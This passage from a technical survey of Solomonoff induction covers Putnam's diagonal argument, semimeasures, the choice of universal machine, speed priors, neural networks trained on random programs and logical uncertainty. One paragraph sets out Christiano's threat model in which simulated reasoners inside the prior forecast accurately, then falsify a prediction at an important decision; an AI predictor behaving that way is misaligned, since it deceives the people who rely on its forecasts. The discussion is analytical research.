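The proof constructs a sequence that defeats a given predictor. Take any computable predictor and write a program that runs it at every step, then prints whichever digit the predictor considered less likely, or 0 if there is a tie. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. But the predictor never gives the next digit a probability above 1/2, so it never learns the pattern and loses at least one bit at every step. A rival that simply runs the program that prints the sequence loses nothing. (The program may be unable to detect an exact tie, but it can calculate each forecast to within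 0.01 and print the digit with the lower estimate. The predictor then gives that digit a probability of at most 0.51, which is enough for the proof.)

Against the small mixture of "always 1", "alternate" and the coin, the adversarial program prints only zeros. The mixture first gives 1 a probability of 7/8, so the program prints 0. The mixture loses three bits, and that 0 rules out every hypothesis except the coin. From then on, the mixture gives 0 and 1 probability 1/2 each, and the program breaks the ties by printing 0. The mixture loses one bit on each further zero, so after ten digits it has lost 12 bits, while the rule "always 0" has lost none.

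Adding "always 0" to the mixture lets it learn the all-zeros sequence quickly, but creates another adversarial sequence. Suppose "always 0" gets a weight of 1/2 and the other weights are halved. The probability of a 1 is 7/16 at first, so the program prints 1, which rules out "always 0". It then prints 0, which rules out "always 1", and another 0, which rules out "alternate". Only the coin is left, and the sequence continues with zeros. After ten digits of 1, 0, 0, 0, …, the new mixture has lost 13 bits. Adding this sequence to the mixture would lead to another adversarial sequence, and so on. Hutter, who has developed and defended Solomonoff's theory for decades, accepts this point. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) says that every computable predictor can suffer infinite regret relative to another that takes about the same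 time to run.

The same argument shows that $M$ is not computable. Leike and Hutter suppose that it is and construct the adversarial sequence, whose first $t$ digits would have probability at most $2^{-t}$ under $M$. But the sequence would also be computable, so it would have some fixed weight $w$ in the mixture, and the probability of its first $t$ digits could never fall below $w$. This is a contradiction, because $2^{-t}$ is smaller than $w$ for large enough $t$.

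Putnam thought the problem was specific to methods like Carnap's. He suggested instead that scientists propose hypotheses over time and always accept the earliest proposal that fits the data. If the true hypothesis is ever proposed, this method eventually accepts it and never abandons it. But as Sterkenburg explains, building on work by Kelly, Juhl and Glymour, the method depends on where the proposals come from. No program can list every computable hypothesis without also listing texts that fail to define one, so the source of proposals either is not computable or leaves some of these hypotheses out. A Bayesian who receives hypotheses from outside can do just as well. Putnam's theorem therefore applies to every method, Bayesian or not, that has to work from the data alone.

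### How semimeasures avoid the argument

Levin's definition avoids the diagonal argument by allowing hypotheses that are only partly defined. Sterkenburg compares this with the fact that no program can list exactly the programs that take a number and always return a number. If a program could list them as $f_1, f_2, \dots$, then $g(n) = f_n(n) + 1$ would also always return a number, so it should be in the list, but it differs from every $f_n$ on the input $n$. The contradiction disappears if the list may also include programs that sometimes run forever, because $g$ runs forever whenever $f_n(n)$ does. A program can produce this larger list by going through all possible program texts in order.

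Levin did the same for probabilities. No program can list all the computable probability distributions and nothing else, but a program can list all the monotone machines, including those that print a few digits and then run forever without printing more. For example, a program that prints a single 0 and nothing more contributes to $M(0)$, but not to $M(00)$ or $M(01)$, so $M(0)$ is larger than $M(00) + M(01)$, and $M$ is a semimeasure.

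$M$ is a lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others. A program can approximate $M(x)$ from below by running all the inputs in parallel and adding $2^{-|p|}$ whenever an input $p$ has made $U$ print $x$. But it cannot construct the adversarial sequence, because it has only lower bounds on $M(x0)$ and $M(x1)$. An input that is still running might raise either bound, so the program cannot determine which digit is less likely.

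Researchers have suggested that the missing probability represents the chance that the data will end. Sterkenburg doubts this, because if strings of digits can represent every prediction problem, they should also be able to represent the end of the data. Sterkenburg sees semimeasures mainly as a technical device for making the class contain a universal member.

### Why its predictions are only limit-computable

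An agent also needs forecasts, which are ratios of prior probabilities, $M(xa)/M(x)$. A program can only approximate the numerator and denominator from below, so the forecast is limit-computable. Suppose the agent has found a 10-digit program that continues the data with a 0 and a 12-digit program that continues them with a 1. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so the agent estimates the probability of a 0 as 0.8. Then a slow 8-digit program finishes printing the data and continues them with a 1, which lowers the estimate to 4/21, or 0.19. Next, a 7-digit program continues them with a 0, which raises the estimate to 36/53, or 0.68.

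No program can approximate $M$'s forecasts from below, using estimates that only rise toward the true values. Leike and Hutter proved this in 2015, and Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof based on Putnam's original argument. If such a program existed, we could use it to build a computable sequence that $M$ fails to learn. The sequence starts with a run of 1s. Since $M$ learns every computable pattern, its probability for another 1 must eventually exceed 1/2, and the program can confirm this because its estimates never overshoot. We then add a 0, return to 1s until the probability of another 1 exceeds 1/2 again, add another 0, and so on. $M$ is wrong infinitely often on this sequence, which contradicts the claim that it learns every computable pattern. Approximation from below is enough for this construction because it only has to detect probabilities above 1/2.

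There are two ways to deal with the missing probability in $M$. One is to rescale the forecasts so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to one. The other is to remove the programs that eventually stop printing, which requires knowing which ones they are. Leike and Hutter worked out the computability of each version:

| Version of the prior | Probability of a string | Forecast of the next digit |
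|---|---|---|
| $M$ itself | lower semicomputable, not computable | limit-computable, not lower semicomputable |
| $M$ with its forecasts rescaled | limit-computable, not lower semicomputable | limit-computable, not lower semicomputable |
| $M$ without programs that stop printing | not limit-computable, for some universal machines | not limit-computable, for some universal machines |

Rescaling preserves the regret bound because it never lowers the probability of a string. Removing the programs that stop printing can make even the forecasts impossible to compute as the limit of successive guesses.

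### Why an agent cannot use it at any finite time

Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal must be at least limit-computable to be useful, because we can then approximate it, stop at any moment, and use the current answer.

Sterkenburg replies that an agent that has to make a forecast must decide when to stop refining its approximation. If a program makes that decision, the approximation and the stopping rule together form a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies. For example, an agent could run the first $n$ programs for $n^2$ steps each before forecasting digit $n$, but there is a computable sequence on which it would never do better than guessing. If no program makes the decision, the agent needs an ability that no computer has. Either way, the agent lacks a predictor that learns every computable pattern.

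Weakening the standard to accept limit-computable predictors as legitimate methods does not give us one whose regret is limited relative to all the others. The diagonal argument still applies, so for any limit-computable predictor there is a limit-computable sequence that it never learns. Sterkenburg shows that the same is true at every higher level of the standard hierarchy of non-computable functions.

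Sterkenburg points out that if we instead give up on computability and value $M$ only because it learns every computable pattern, we have little reason to prefer it to a plain mixture of all the computable probability distributions. The mixture also learns every computable pattern, its probabilities add up to one, and its assumption about the world is easier to state. Semimeasures were introduced to stay close to what a program can do.

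A particular approximation may still work well in practice despite Putnam's argument, because the sequence it fails to predict is constructed specifically to make it fail, and an agent may never encounter anything similar. But if an approximation does predict well, this is because its hypotheses suit the data, not because of the universal prior's guarantee for all computable patterns.

### The choice of universal machine

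There are infinitely many universal machines, and each gives a different prior. The usual defence of picking one arbitrarily is that any two universal machines can imitate each other. If $U$ can imitate $V$ with a code of $c$ digits, the prior based on $U$ gives every string at least $2^{-c}$ times the probability that the prior based on $V$ does. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in algorithmic information theory therefore treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant, and prove only theorems that are true for every universal machine.

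The constant can be enormous, though. For example, we can build a universal machine $U'$ from an ordinary one, $U$, as follows. If the first 100 input digits are all 0, $U'$ passes the rest of the input to $U$. Otherwise, it prints a thousand 1s followed by 0s forever. $U'$ is universal because it can run any program for $U$ with 100 zeros added to the front. But after a thousand 1s, its prior gives another 1 a probability of less than one in $10^{30}$. If a 1 comes anyway, the prior predicts as $U$'s prior would from then on. This mistake is consistent with the theory, because it adds only about 100 bits to the regret.

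The number 100 was arbitrary, and Young notes that a poor enough choice of machine can make the error bounds as large as we like. Ebtekar and colleagues also accept that universal priors can distribute their probability in any way over strings of a given length. So for any fixed amount of data, the theory alone does not determine what an agent should predict.

Defenders can still appeal to long-run convergence. If a computable probability distribution generates the data, then with probability one the forecasts of all universal priors converge to the true probabilities, and so to each other. But Sterkenburg reports that for any two universal priors, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge.

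The choice of machine also affects the claim that the prior justifies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. A pattern with a short program on one machine may need a long one on another. Sterkenburg notes that we can define the same family of priors by feeding the machine digits from a biased coin instead of a fair one, and then a program's length no longer determines its weight. The prior learns so much because of dominance, which requires only that every hypothesis has some positive weight. Solomonoff's definition gives shorter programs more weight, but the convergence theorem does not depend on that preference.

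### Neth's dilemma and the gold standard

Solomonoff accepted that the prior was not computable, but in 1997 suggested that it could be "a kind of 'gold standard'" for systems that learn from data. On this view, a practical system should approximate it, for example by limiting how many steps each program may take. As these limits increase, the approximation approaches the prior.

Sterkenburg describes a dilemma that Neth posed for this defence in 2023. Defenders respond to worries about the choice of machine by saying that all universal priors agree in the long run, and to worries about computability by saying that agents can use a computable approximation. But two computable approximations need not agree in the long run, so the second answer undermines the first.

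For example, on a sequence of all zeros, the original small mixture gives the next zero a probability of 1/2 forever, while the version that includes "always 0" gives it more than 0.999 after ten digits. Their predictions never converge, however much data they receive. Designers could restore convergence by agreeing to use only approximations that rule out the same sequences. But those approximations would all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, which the universal prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

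Even such crude mixtures can count as approximations of the universal prior. Sterkenburg shows that, for any computable predictor, we can choose a universal machine and a set of limits that make the predictor count as an approximation. We only have to design the machine so that, within those limits, it imitates only that predictor. Describing machine learning as progress towards Solomonoff's ideal is therefore empty, because it would be true whatever methods researchers had developed.

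Sterkenburg thinks "approximate the ideal" is little better as advice. It does not specify which of the infinitely many universal priors to approximate, or which of two approximations is better after a limited amount of data. Every approximation also loses the ability to learn all computable patterns, which is what made the ideal attractive. The advice then amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible. An argument for a particular machine or approximation would add guidance, but it would really be an argument for particular assumptions about the world, and Sterkenburg thinks designers would do better to examine those assumptions directly.

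This criticism is largely right, although the remaining advice is worth more than it may seem, because extra hypotheses add little to the bound on regret. But that bound holds for any mixture, including computable ones, so designers can use it without invoking the universal prior.

### The defenders' reply

Ebtekar and colleagues, who name Neth and Sterkenburg among the critics they are answering, begin with the fact that every learner needs assumptions. Suppose an unknown function maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range, and we have seen it map 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The natural guess is that it maps every number to itself, but the remainder of $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ after division by 19 fits the observations equally well and maps 0 to 9. There are $19^{16}$ functions that fit, and equally many of them give each possible answer for 0.

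The same counting argument applies when a learner tries to infer from past problems which functions are likely. After any number of problems, equally many possibilities remain for each candidate for the next function, so experience alone cannot justify the learner's starting assumptions. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the only known answer is to favour hypotheses that are accessible to the learner.

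They define accessibility by giving the universal machine an extra tape, $q$, that contains all the information the learner already has. For an AI system with a terminal, this might be everything on its disks and the web. The text of *Hamlet* is long but highly accessible to a system that can download it with a short command. The prior $M^q$ then favours programs that are short given $q$. On this account, nobody has to find the one correct measure of simplicity, and a learner with a better programming language can include it in $q$.

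Their main theorem limits the regret of $M^q$ relative to any predictor by the amount of information about the data that is in the predictor's code but not in $q$, plus a constant that depends on the universal machine. Another predictor can do much better only if its code contains part of the answer, such as next year's sports results. This improves on an older limit based on the length of the predictor's code. A long string of random digits in the code can make the older limit huge, but it hardly affects the new one because the digits contain no information about the data. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create such information from nothing.

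This is a good answer to the charge that the prior is falsely presented as objective, because it makes the dependence on the learner's situation explicit. It doesn't fully solve the problem of bad machines. On the machine $U'$, every useful program still has to start with 100 zeros, even if the extra tape contains a better language, so the 100 bits reappear in the theorem's constant. Ebtekar and colleagues note that we can choose the universal machine to make the constants small. That is reasonable, but someone then has to choose a sensible machine before the theorem guarantees much.

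The theorem also does not apply to a predictor that a bounded agent could run, because $M^q$ is not computable either. Ebtekar and colleagues call $M^q$ a formal optimum for unlimited computation. They think it is useful for explaining why large neural networks generalize to new data, and cite early evidence that such networks favour functions with short descriptions, though they say the extent of this tendency is not yet clear. They also suggest that general-purpose AI systems could aim for a similar regret bound when they have far more computing power than the predictors they compete with.

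With that condition, the advice becomes practical, because a system can only include predictors it has time to run. It then faces a trade-off between computing time and the amount of data it needs. This trade-off is not part of the universal prior. Ebtekar and colleagues leave its analysis to other work, including research on speed priors, which give less weight to slow programs.

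## Priors that can be computed

The universal prior is not computable because a program that is still running may add to the total, no matter how long it has run. A prior that penalizes running time removes this obstacle, since the longer a program takes, the less it can add. *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) proposed such a prior. Other researchers set fixed limits on time and program length, or train neural networks to imitate a mixture that is too large to calculate.

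### Speed priors

Schmidhuber's definition uses a procedure called FAST, which works in phases. In phase $i$, it runs every program $p$ of at most $i$ digits for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps, where $|p|$ is the program's length. A 3-digit program gets 4 steps in phase 5 and 8 steps in phase 6, while a 4-digit program gets half as many. The prior probability of a string $x$ is

$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) = \sum_{i} 2^{-i} \sum_{p} 2^{-|p|}$$

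where the inner sum is over the programs that print $x$ in phase $i$. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that a program that takes $t$ steps to print $x$ contributes about $2^{-2|p|}/t$ to this total. They also propose a variant, $S_{Kt}$, in which it contributes $2^{-|p|}/t$.

Suppose a 20-digit program and a 35-digit program have both printed the data so far, but disagree about the next digit. The short program takes $n^3$ steps to print $n$ digits, and the long one takes $n$ steps. After 1,024 digits, the short program has taken $2^{30}$ steps, about a billion, and the long one has taken $2^{10}$. Their weights are:

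| Prior | Short, slow program | Long, fast program | Favoured program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | $2^{-20}$ | $2^{-35}$ | short, by 32,768 to 1 |
| $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | $2^{-70}$ | $2^{-80}$ | short, by 1,024 to 1 |
| $S_{Kt}$ | $2^{-50}$ | $2^{-45}$ | long, by 32 to 1 |

$S_{\text{Fast}}$ still favours the short program because this prior counts length twice. But the gap in running time keeps growing, so the fast program eventually becomes more probable under both speed priors, after about 180 digits under $S_{Kt}$ and after 32,768 under $S_{\text{Fast}}$. Under the universal prior, the odds never change.

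The penalty is an assumption about the world as well as a convenience. Under $S_{Kt}$, the strings that no program can print within $t$ steps have a combined probability of at most $1/t$. An article on the website Serious Science defends the speed prior as a way to turn "resource limitations into a priori probabilities", and supposes that a program drawn from this prior computes the history of the universe. Nobody knows whether that is true, but the assumption does little harm if it is false, because a million extra steps add only 20 bits to a hypothesis's penalty.

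### What speed priors can learn, and how long they take

Filan and colleagues proved that $S_{Kt}$ predicts well if some program can calculate the true probabilities, to within a constant factor, in polynomial time (at most a fixed power of the data's length). The 20-digit program above meets this condition. Its weight after $n$ digits is $2^{-20}/n^3$, so the regret of $S_{Kt}$ relative to it is at most $20 + 3\log_2 n$ bits. The bound is 50 bits after 1,024 digits and 80 bits after about a million.

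This bound keeps growing, unlike the universal prior's regret, but the average loss per digit shrinks to zero. An agent that always guesses the digit with the higher probability under $S_{Kt}$ loses at least one bit on each wrong guess, so it makes at most 80 wrong guesses in the first million digits. When the data are partly random, it makes at most on the order of $\sqrt{n \log n}$ more mistakes than an agent that knows the true probabilities.

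For $S_{\text{Fast}}$, Filan and colleagues could prove a similar bound only for sequences with no randomness, again because $S_{\text{Fast}}$ counts length twice. A program needs about $n$ digits of input to print a particular series of $n$ coin tosses, so $S_{\text{Fast}}$ gives the series a weight of roughly $2^{-2n}$, while its true probability is $2^{-n}$. The bound on regret is then about one bit per toss, which guarantees nothing. They suspect that $S_{\text{Fast}}$ lacks the stronger guarantee but left the question open.

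On the other hand, $S_{\text{Fast}}$ is much quicker to calculate. The table shows how the time needed to approximate each prior, to within a fixed percentage, grows with the length of the data:

| Prior | Any data | Data that some program prints in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | at most exponential, but not polynomial | polynomial |
| $S_{Kt}$ | at most doubly exponential, but not polynomial | at most exponential |

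Both calculations run the phases of FAST and stop when the remaining contributions must be small. Suppose a string has a prior probability of $2^{-20}$, and we want to find at least half of it. After $k$ phases, the remaining contributions to $S_{\text{Fast}}$ total at most $2^{-k}$, so 22 phases are enough, or about 176 million steps. For $S_{Kt}$, many long programs might finish quickly, and the best bound Filan and colleagues have on their total contribution is $2/(k+1)$. Their method then needs about four million phases, and the number of steps has more than a million digits. A better method might be faster, since their upper and lower limits still differ.

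No algorithm can compute either prior in polynomial time for all data. If one could, a polynomial-time program could use it to build Putnam's adversarial sequence, which the prior would fail to learn. But both priors learn every sequence that a polynomial-time program can generate. In general, a predictor that learns every sequence in a class like this must take longer to run than the programs that generate the sequences.

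### Fixed limits on time and length

A designer can get a faster predictor by choosing the limits in advance. Filan and colleagues describe a result of this kind that Vovk published in 1989. If the designer sets a polynomial limit on running time and lets program length grow with the logarithm of the data's length, then some polynomial-time predictor learns every probability distribution within those limits. But it fails on some distributions whose running time grows as a higher power of the data's length, and the designer has no principled way to decide how high to set the limit. $S_{Kt}$ avoids this choice, but its running time is enormous.

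*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) defines a simpler mixture. It includes only programs of at most $L$ digits, stops each one after $s$ steps, and ignores any output after the first $n$ digits. A program $p$ within these limits still has a weight of $2^{-|p|}$, so the mixture's regret relative to it is at most $|p|$ bits.

Calculating this mixture directly means running every program on the list, which takes up to two trillion steps with $L = 30$ and $s = 1{,}000$. With $L = 100$, it takes up to $2.5 \times 10^{33}$ steps, even though 100 binary digits encode only about 12 letters of ordinary text. If no program within the limits prints the data, the mixture gives the data a probability of zero and cannot forecast. Designers can prevent this by giving half the total weight to a fair coin. This adds at most one bit to the regret relative to each program,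 and the agent loses at most one bit more than the coin.

Time limits are also relevant to a concern about the universal prior that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised in 2016. He argued that the prior may favour hypotheses containing reasoners who manipulate its predictions. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. Those beings could work out that agents elsewhere use the universal prior, and arrange for an easily specified part of their own universe to reproduce such an agent's data. They would predict accurately until a forecast affected an important decision, and then change it to suit themselves. The correct hypothesis has to specify both the laws of the agent's world and where in that world the agent's data appear, so it might be a longer program. A speed penalty lowers the weight of programs that simulate universes,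 but under $S_{Kt}$ a simulation of $2^{100}$ steps loses only 100 bits, and a correct simulation on the same scale loses just as much. A strict time limit excludes both, though it cannot guarantee that the remaining programs are free of such manipulation. Critics reply that the beings could not calculate the prior they want to influence, since it is not computable, and that their hypothesis loses weight with every false forecast. However, a rough approximation might be enough for the beings' purposes, and the loss of weight limits how often they could succeed but not how much damage a single false forecast could do.

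### Networks trained on random programs

Calculating a cut-off mixture requires running every program, but drawing a sample from it requires running only one. To train neural networks on such samples, Grau-Moya and colleagues repeatedly generated a random program, ran it, and had the networks predict each symbol of its output from the symbols before it.

The network's average loss is lowest when its forecasts equal those of the mixture. In the earlier example of a mixture of "always 1", "alternate" and a coin, 5 in 14 of the sequences that start with 1 continue with 0, so a network trained on samples from that mixture would do best by forecasting a 0 with probability 5/14 after an initial 1. After training, the network's parameters stay fixed, and it adapts to new data only through the symbols it has read. The heavy computation happens once, during training, and each later forecast takes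 little computation.

For their main experiment, Grau-Moya and colleagues designed a small programming language with seven instructions. They ran each program for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and kept up to 256 symbols of output. They compared several types of network in three sizes. These included transformers, which today's language models use, and LSTMs, an older type that reads a sequence one symbol at a time.

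The first test of the method used a simpler source of data, for which an exact Bayesian predictor is available. The largest transformer matched that predictor, and the largest LSTM nearly did. But on sequences four times as long as those in training, the transformers failed, and the LSTMs performed best.

Grau-Moya and colleagues had no exact predictor for the random programs, so they compared the networks with a bound. They took the program that had generated each sequence, removed its redundant instructions and calculated its prior probability. All the networks had a lower average loss than this probability implied, even though they never saw the programs. This is encouraging, but it does not show how close the networks came to the ideal, because an exact mixture includes the program among its hypotheses and would always do at least as well as the bound. Transformers trained on random programs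 also became slightly more accurate on 15 unfamiliar tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the networks are universal predictors.

Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, replaced the random programs with LSTMs whose parameters were random. Each LSTM turned noise into a partly predictable string, and later LSTMs processed the results again. Bloem proved that each further round yields a mixture that includes the previous one, up to a constant factor. With suitable networks, $n + 2$ rounds cover everything a universal machine can do in $n$ steps. But the constant shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so the guarantee is weaker for deeper computations.

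Bloem trained transformers on about 20 million of these strings, then tested them on real text and computer code that they had never seen. The transformers predicted this data much better than a simple model based on how often short character sequences appeared in the same passage, and larger transformers did better. When Bloem trained one of them further on Wikipedia or the Linux source code, it reached about the same final performance as a fresh network with roughly a million fewer examples. That figure excludes the 20 million synthetic examples, so this approach reduces the total number of training examples only if many tasks share them.

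The same transformers failed some very easy tests. In one, the data consisted of six random binary digits, then the same six in reverse, then six new ones, and so on. A short program can predict half of these digits perfectly, but Bloem's model did not learn the rule. Bloem therefore calls the name "universal" a slight overstatement. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) deliberately gives up universality. It trains a transformer only on synthetic sequences, drawn from a prior aimed at a particular kind of structure, and tests whether the transformer can infer the patterns of natural language from context alone.

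### Language models as approximations

Some researchers describe ordinary language models in similar terms. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) argue in their review, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, that learning to predict text from many different tasks implicitly trains a network to perform Bayesian inference about which task it faces. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) goes further and uses the training process to construct a prior that never exceeds the universal prior. A theorem of this kind is little guide to how well a model predicts, because, as Sterkenburg showed, any computable predictor counts as an approximation of some universal prior.

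A more informative question is how much an approximation loses. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, assume that a network's expected total loss on data drawn from the mixture exceeds the mixture's own by at most $\eta$ bits. The network's extra prediction error, averaged over environments according to the training prior, is then at most on the order of $\eta$. But in a single environment with prior weight $w$, the extra error can be on the order of $\eta/w$.

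Suppose the mixture gives some opening string a probability of $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. Take a network that matches the mixture everywhere, except that after this opening it gives 0 and 1 equal probability for the next 10,485 digits. Each of these forecasts adds at most one bit to the expected loss when the opening occurs, so together they add at most 0.01 bits on average over all data. Now suppose the agent's environment always begins with this opening and continues with a fixed sequence. The network still gives each of the 10,485 digits a probability of 1/2, so its total squared error there is over 5,000. The mixture's total is below 14 if the environment's weight in the mixture is also about $2^{-20}$.

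Li and Teng constructed this failure to show that their bound is tight, so we cannot infer from it how often trained networks fail in this way. But it does show that a good average score cannot rule the failure out. They also prove that if no environment is more than $C$ times as likely in use as in training, the expected error is at most on the order of $\log C + C\eta$. Designers who care about a rare kind of task can therefore reduce the risk by including more of it in the training data.

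Training may also fail to find the best network. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw et al., 2026) introduces a training objective that rewards transformers for having short descriptions. On an algorithmic task, the objective favoured a simple solution that generalized well, but standard training methods did not find it from a random starting point.

### Program length and continuous parameters

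A neural network has parameters that vary continuously, whereas the universal prior is a sum over programs. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect the two using a Bayesian agent with a prior over the parameters $w$ of a statistical model. The probability the agent gives to $n$ observations, called the evidence $Z_n$, is an average over all parameter values. They show that a single program can generate data with almost the same probabilities as the agent gives.

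The program starts with the whole range of parameters, divides it into cells, chooses one at random according to the prior, and repeats this within the chosen cell. Before printing observation $t$, it shrinks the cell until the log-probability of that observation varies by at most $1/t^2$ within it. These errors add up to at most $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, for any number of observations, so the program's probability for any data is within a factor of about 5.2 of $Z_n$. The proof requires the model's probabilities to be computable, to stay above some positive minimum and to change smoothly enough with the parameters.

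Because the program is one of those in the universal prior $M$, the loss of $M$ exceeds that of the Bayesian agent by at most a constant. Under some further conditions, for $n$ independent observations from a fixed distribution, it follows that

$$\text{loss of } M \;\le\; B + \lambda \log_2 n - (m-1)\log_2(\log_2 n) + \text{a bounded term}$$

Here $B$ is the total loss, in bits, of the best parameter value. The number $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, which measures the model's effective complexity, and $m$ is a related whole number. In a regular model, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters. It can be smaller in models such as neural networks, where many parameter settings give the same predictions.

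For a coin with an unknown bias, $\lambda$ is 1/2 and $m$ is 1, so the second term is about 10 bits after a million tosses. The length of the program that describes the model stays fixed as data accumulate, while the learning coefficient determines how quickly the number of bits needed to learn the parameters can grow.

The theorem gives an upper limit on the loss of $M$, but it does not show that training a network approximates $M$ or provide a fast predictor. Drawing data from Troiani and Murfet's program can be easy, but calculating a probability directly means adding up all the cells. Their two-parameter example has about 275 billion cells after 1,000 observations.

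### Guarantees for computable Bayesian agents

In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, the philosopher Josiah Lopez-Wild asks more generally what a Bayesian agent can do if its beliefs must be computable. The paper responds to a dispute about standards of rationality. Jennifer Carr defends the study of ideal agents, partly because any standard for limited agents seems to depend on which limits we excuse. David Thorstad defends standards that real agents can meet, even if those standards vary from one agent to another. Lopez-Wild proposes a middle course of requiring only what a Turing machine could do in principle. This standard is the same for everyone, and under it agents are not blamed for failing to do what no computer can do.

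Lopez-Wild applies computability to an old dispute about whether probabilities must be countably additive. Nearly everyone agrees that they should be finitely additive, so that the probability that one of two incompatible events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Countable additivity extends this rule to infinite lists of events. It rules out a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, in which each number has probability zero but some number is certain to win. Some Bayesians would allow belief in such a lottery. Lopez-Wild proves that no probability that is finitely but not countably additive is computable on countably generated spaces, which include the space of infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. Since no bounded agent could have beliefs with such probabilities, Lopez-Wild concludes that countable additivity is the right standard for bounded agents.

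In the lottery, suppose a program has to estimate the probability that the winning number is in some set, and is told in turn whether 0, 1, 2, ... are in the set. After any finite number of answers, the set could contain none of the remaining numbers, making the probability zero, or all of them, making it one, so the program can never safely give an estimate. If each number $k$ instead has probability $2^{-(k+1)}$, ten answers determine the probability to within 0.001.

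Lopez-Wild's standard can show that an ideal is too demanding for bounded agents, but an ideal that meets the standard may still be impractical, as $S_{Kt}$ is.

Two agents with different computable priors may come to agree. A classical theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins shows that one agent's beliefs converge to another's if the first gives positive probability to every event that the second does. The convergence has probability one under the second agent's prior and covers every event that the data could eventually settle.

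Zaffora Blando, in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, gives a condition, suited to computable agents, under which one agent's beliefs converge to another's. A sequence is algorithmically random relative to a prior if it has all the statistical regularities that the prior makes certain and that programs can test for. For a fair coin, one such regularity is that the proportion of 1s approaches one half. Zaffora Blando proves that if two agents have computable priors, and every sequence that is random relative to the first agent's prior is also random relative to the second's, then the second agent's beliefs converge to the first's. Algorithmic randomness has several precise definitions, and the result holds for all the standard ones except one very weak one.

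Suppose one agent is certain that a coin is fair. A second agent gives that hypothesis a probability of 1/4, and gives 3/4 to the hypothesis that 0 comes up a third of the time. If 100 tosses include 50 zeros, the second agent's probability for the biased hypothesis falls below 1%, and its forecasts almost match the first agent's. But a third agent who is certain that the coin is biased this way will never agree with the first, because no sequence is random relative to both of their priors.

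Neth's dilemma arose because two computable approximations of the universal prior may disagree forever. To avoid this under Zaffora Blando's condition, the agents would have to share assumptions about the long-run regularities in the data, but those assumptions could be false. If the first prior is the true probability distribution, the theorem guarantees convergence to the truth, but only with probability one. Putnam's adversarial sequence has probability zero under the prior it defeats, so a guarantee of this kind doesn't cover it.

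As data accumulate, a Bayesian agent expects its probability for a claim to approach one if the claim is true and zero if it is false. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2026) use algorithmic randomness to identify the sequences on which this happens, and the cases in which a program can calculate how quickly it happens. In those cases the agent can work out how much data it needs for a given accuracy, an ability that Mercier and colleagues found missing from limit-computable probabilities.

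## What logical uncertainty is and what a good treatment must do

When an agent cannot finish running a hypothesis, it has to estimate what the hypothesis predicts. Such estimates break the standard laws of probability, and since 1950 philosophers and statisticians have proposed several ways to relax them.

### Uncertainty that thinking could remove

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) separates empirical from logical uncertainty with the example of an observer who knows which program a computer runs but not what it will output. If the computer's input depends on a coin toss that the observer did not see, the uncertainty is empirical, because reasoning alone cannot reveal how the coin landed. If the program instead works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, the uncertainty is logical, because the observer already knows enough to calculate the answer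 but has not yet done so.

Uncertainty is logical if thinking alone could remove it, even if observation could too. For example, an observer who is unsure of a digit of π could calculate it or look it up in a table. Uncertainty about the $10^{100}$th digit is also logical, because there is a known procedure for calculating it, even if nobody could ever finish it.

Many cases involve both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the program outputs the parity of the 87,653rd digit if the coin landed heads, and the parity of the next digit if it landed tails. The observer starts with a probability of 1/2 for "even". If the observer calculates both digits and they have the same parity, the output is certain, whatever the coin did. If their parities differ, the probability is still 1/2, but all the remaining uncertainty is about the coin. The engineer's question about the bridge also involves both kinds,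 because the answer depends on the strength of the steel, which someone has to measure, and on what the equations imply.

Some sentences of arithmetic do not fit neatly into either category. If PA is consistent, it can neither prove nor refute some sentences, so a reasoner who starts only from PA's axioms could never settle them by thinking. Methods that assign a probability to every sentence must cover these too.

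A calculation can provide information even though the data already determine its result. In Claude Shannon's theory of information, processing data never adds information about the data. Asvin G. (2026), in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, replies that the mathematician is uncertain about a conjecture, not about the data. A calculation that raises confidence in the conjecture from 50% to 95% is very informative in this sense.

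### Coherence and logical omniscience

Let $P$ give each sentence of a formal language a number from 0 to 1. $P$ is coherent relative to a theory, such as PA, if it meets two conditions:

1. $P(A) = 1$ whenever the theory proves $A$.
2. $P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B)$ whenever the theory proves that $A$ and $B$ are not both true.

It follows that $P(\text{not } A) = 1 - P(A)$. We can also describe a coherent assignment as a prior over the theory's completions, in which $P(A)$ is the total weight of the completions that contain $A$.

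Now suppose the theory proves that $A$ implies $B$. Then $A$ and "not $B$" cannot both be true, so condition 2 gives

$$P(A \text{ or not } B) = P(A) + 1 - P(B)$$

The left side is at most one, so $P(A) \le P(B)$. Let $A$ be the sentence 1 + 1 = 2, which has probability one, and let $B$ be any theorem. The theory proves $B$, so it also proves that $A$ implies $B$. Every theorem must therefore have probability one, a property called logical omniscience.

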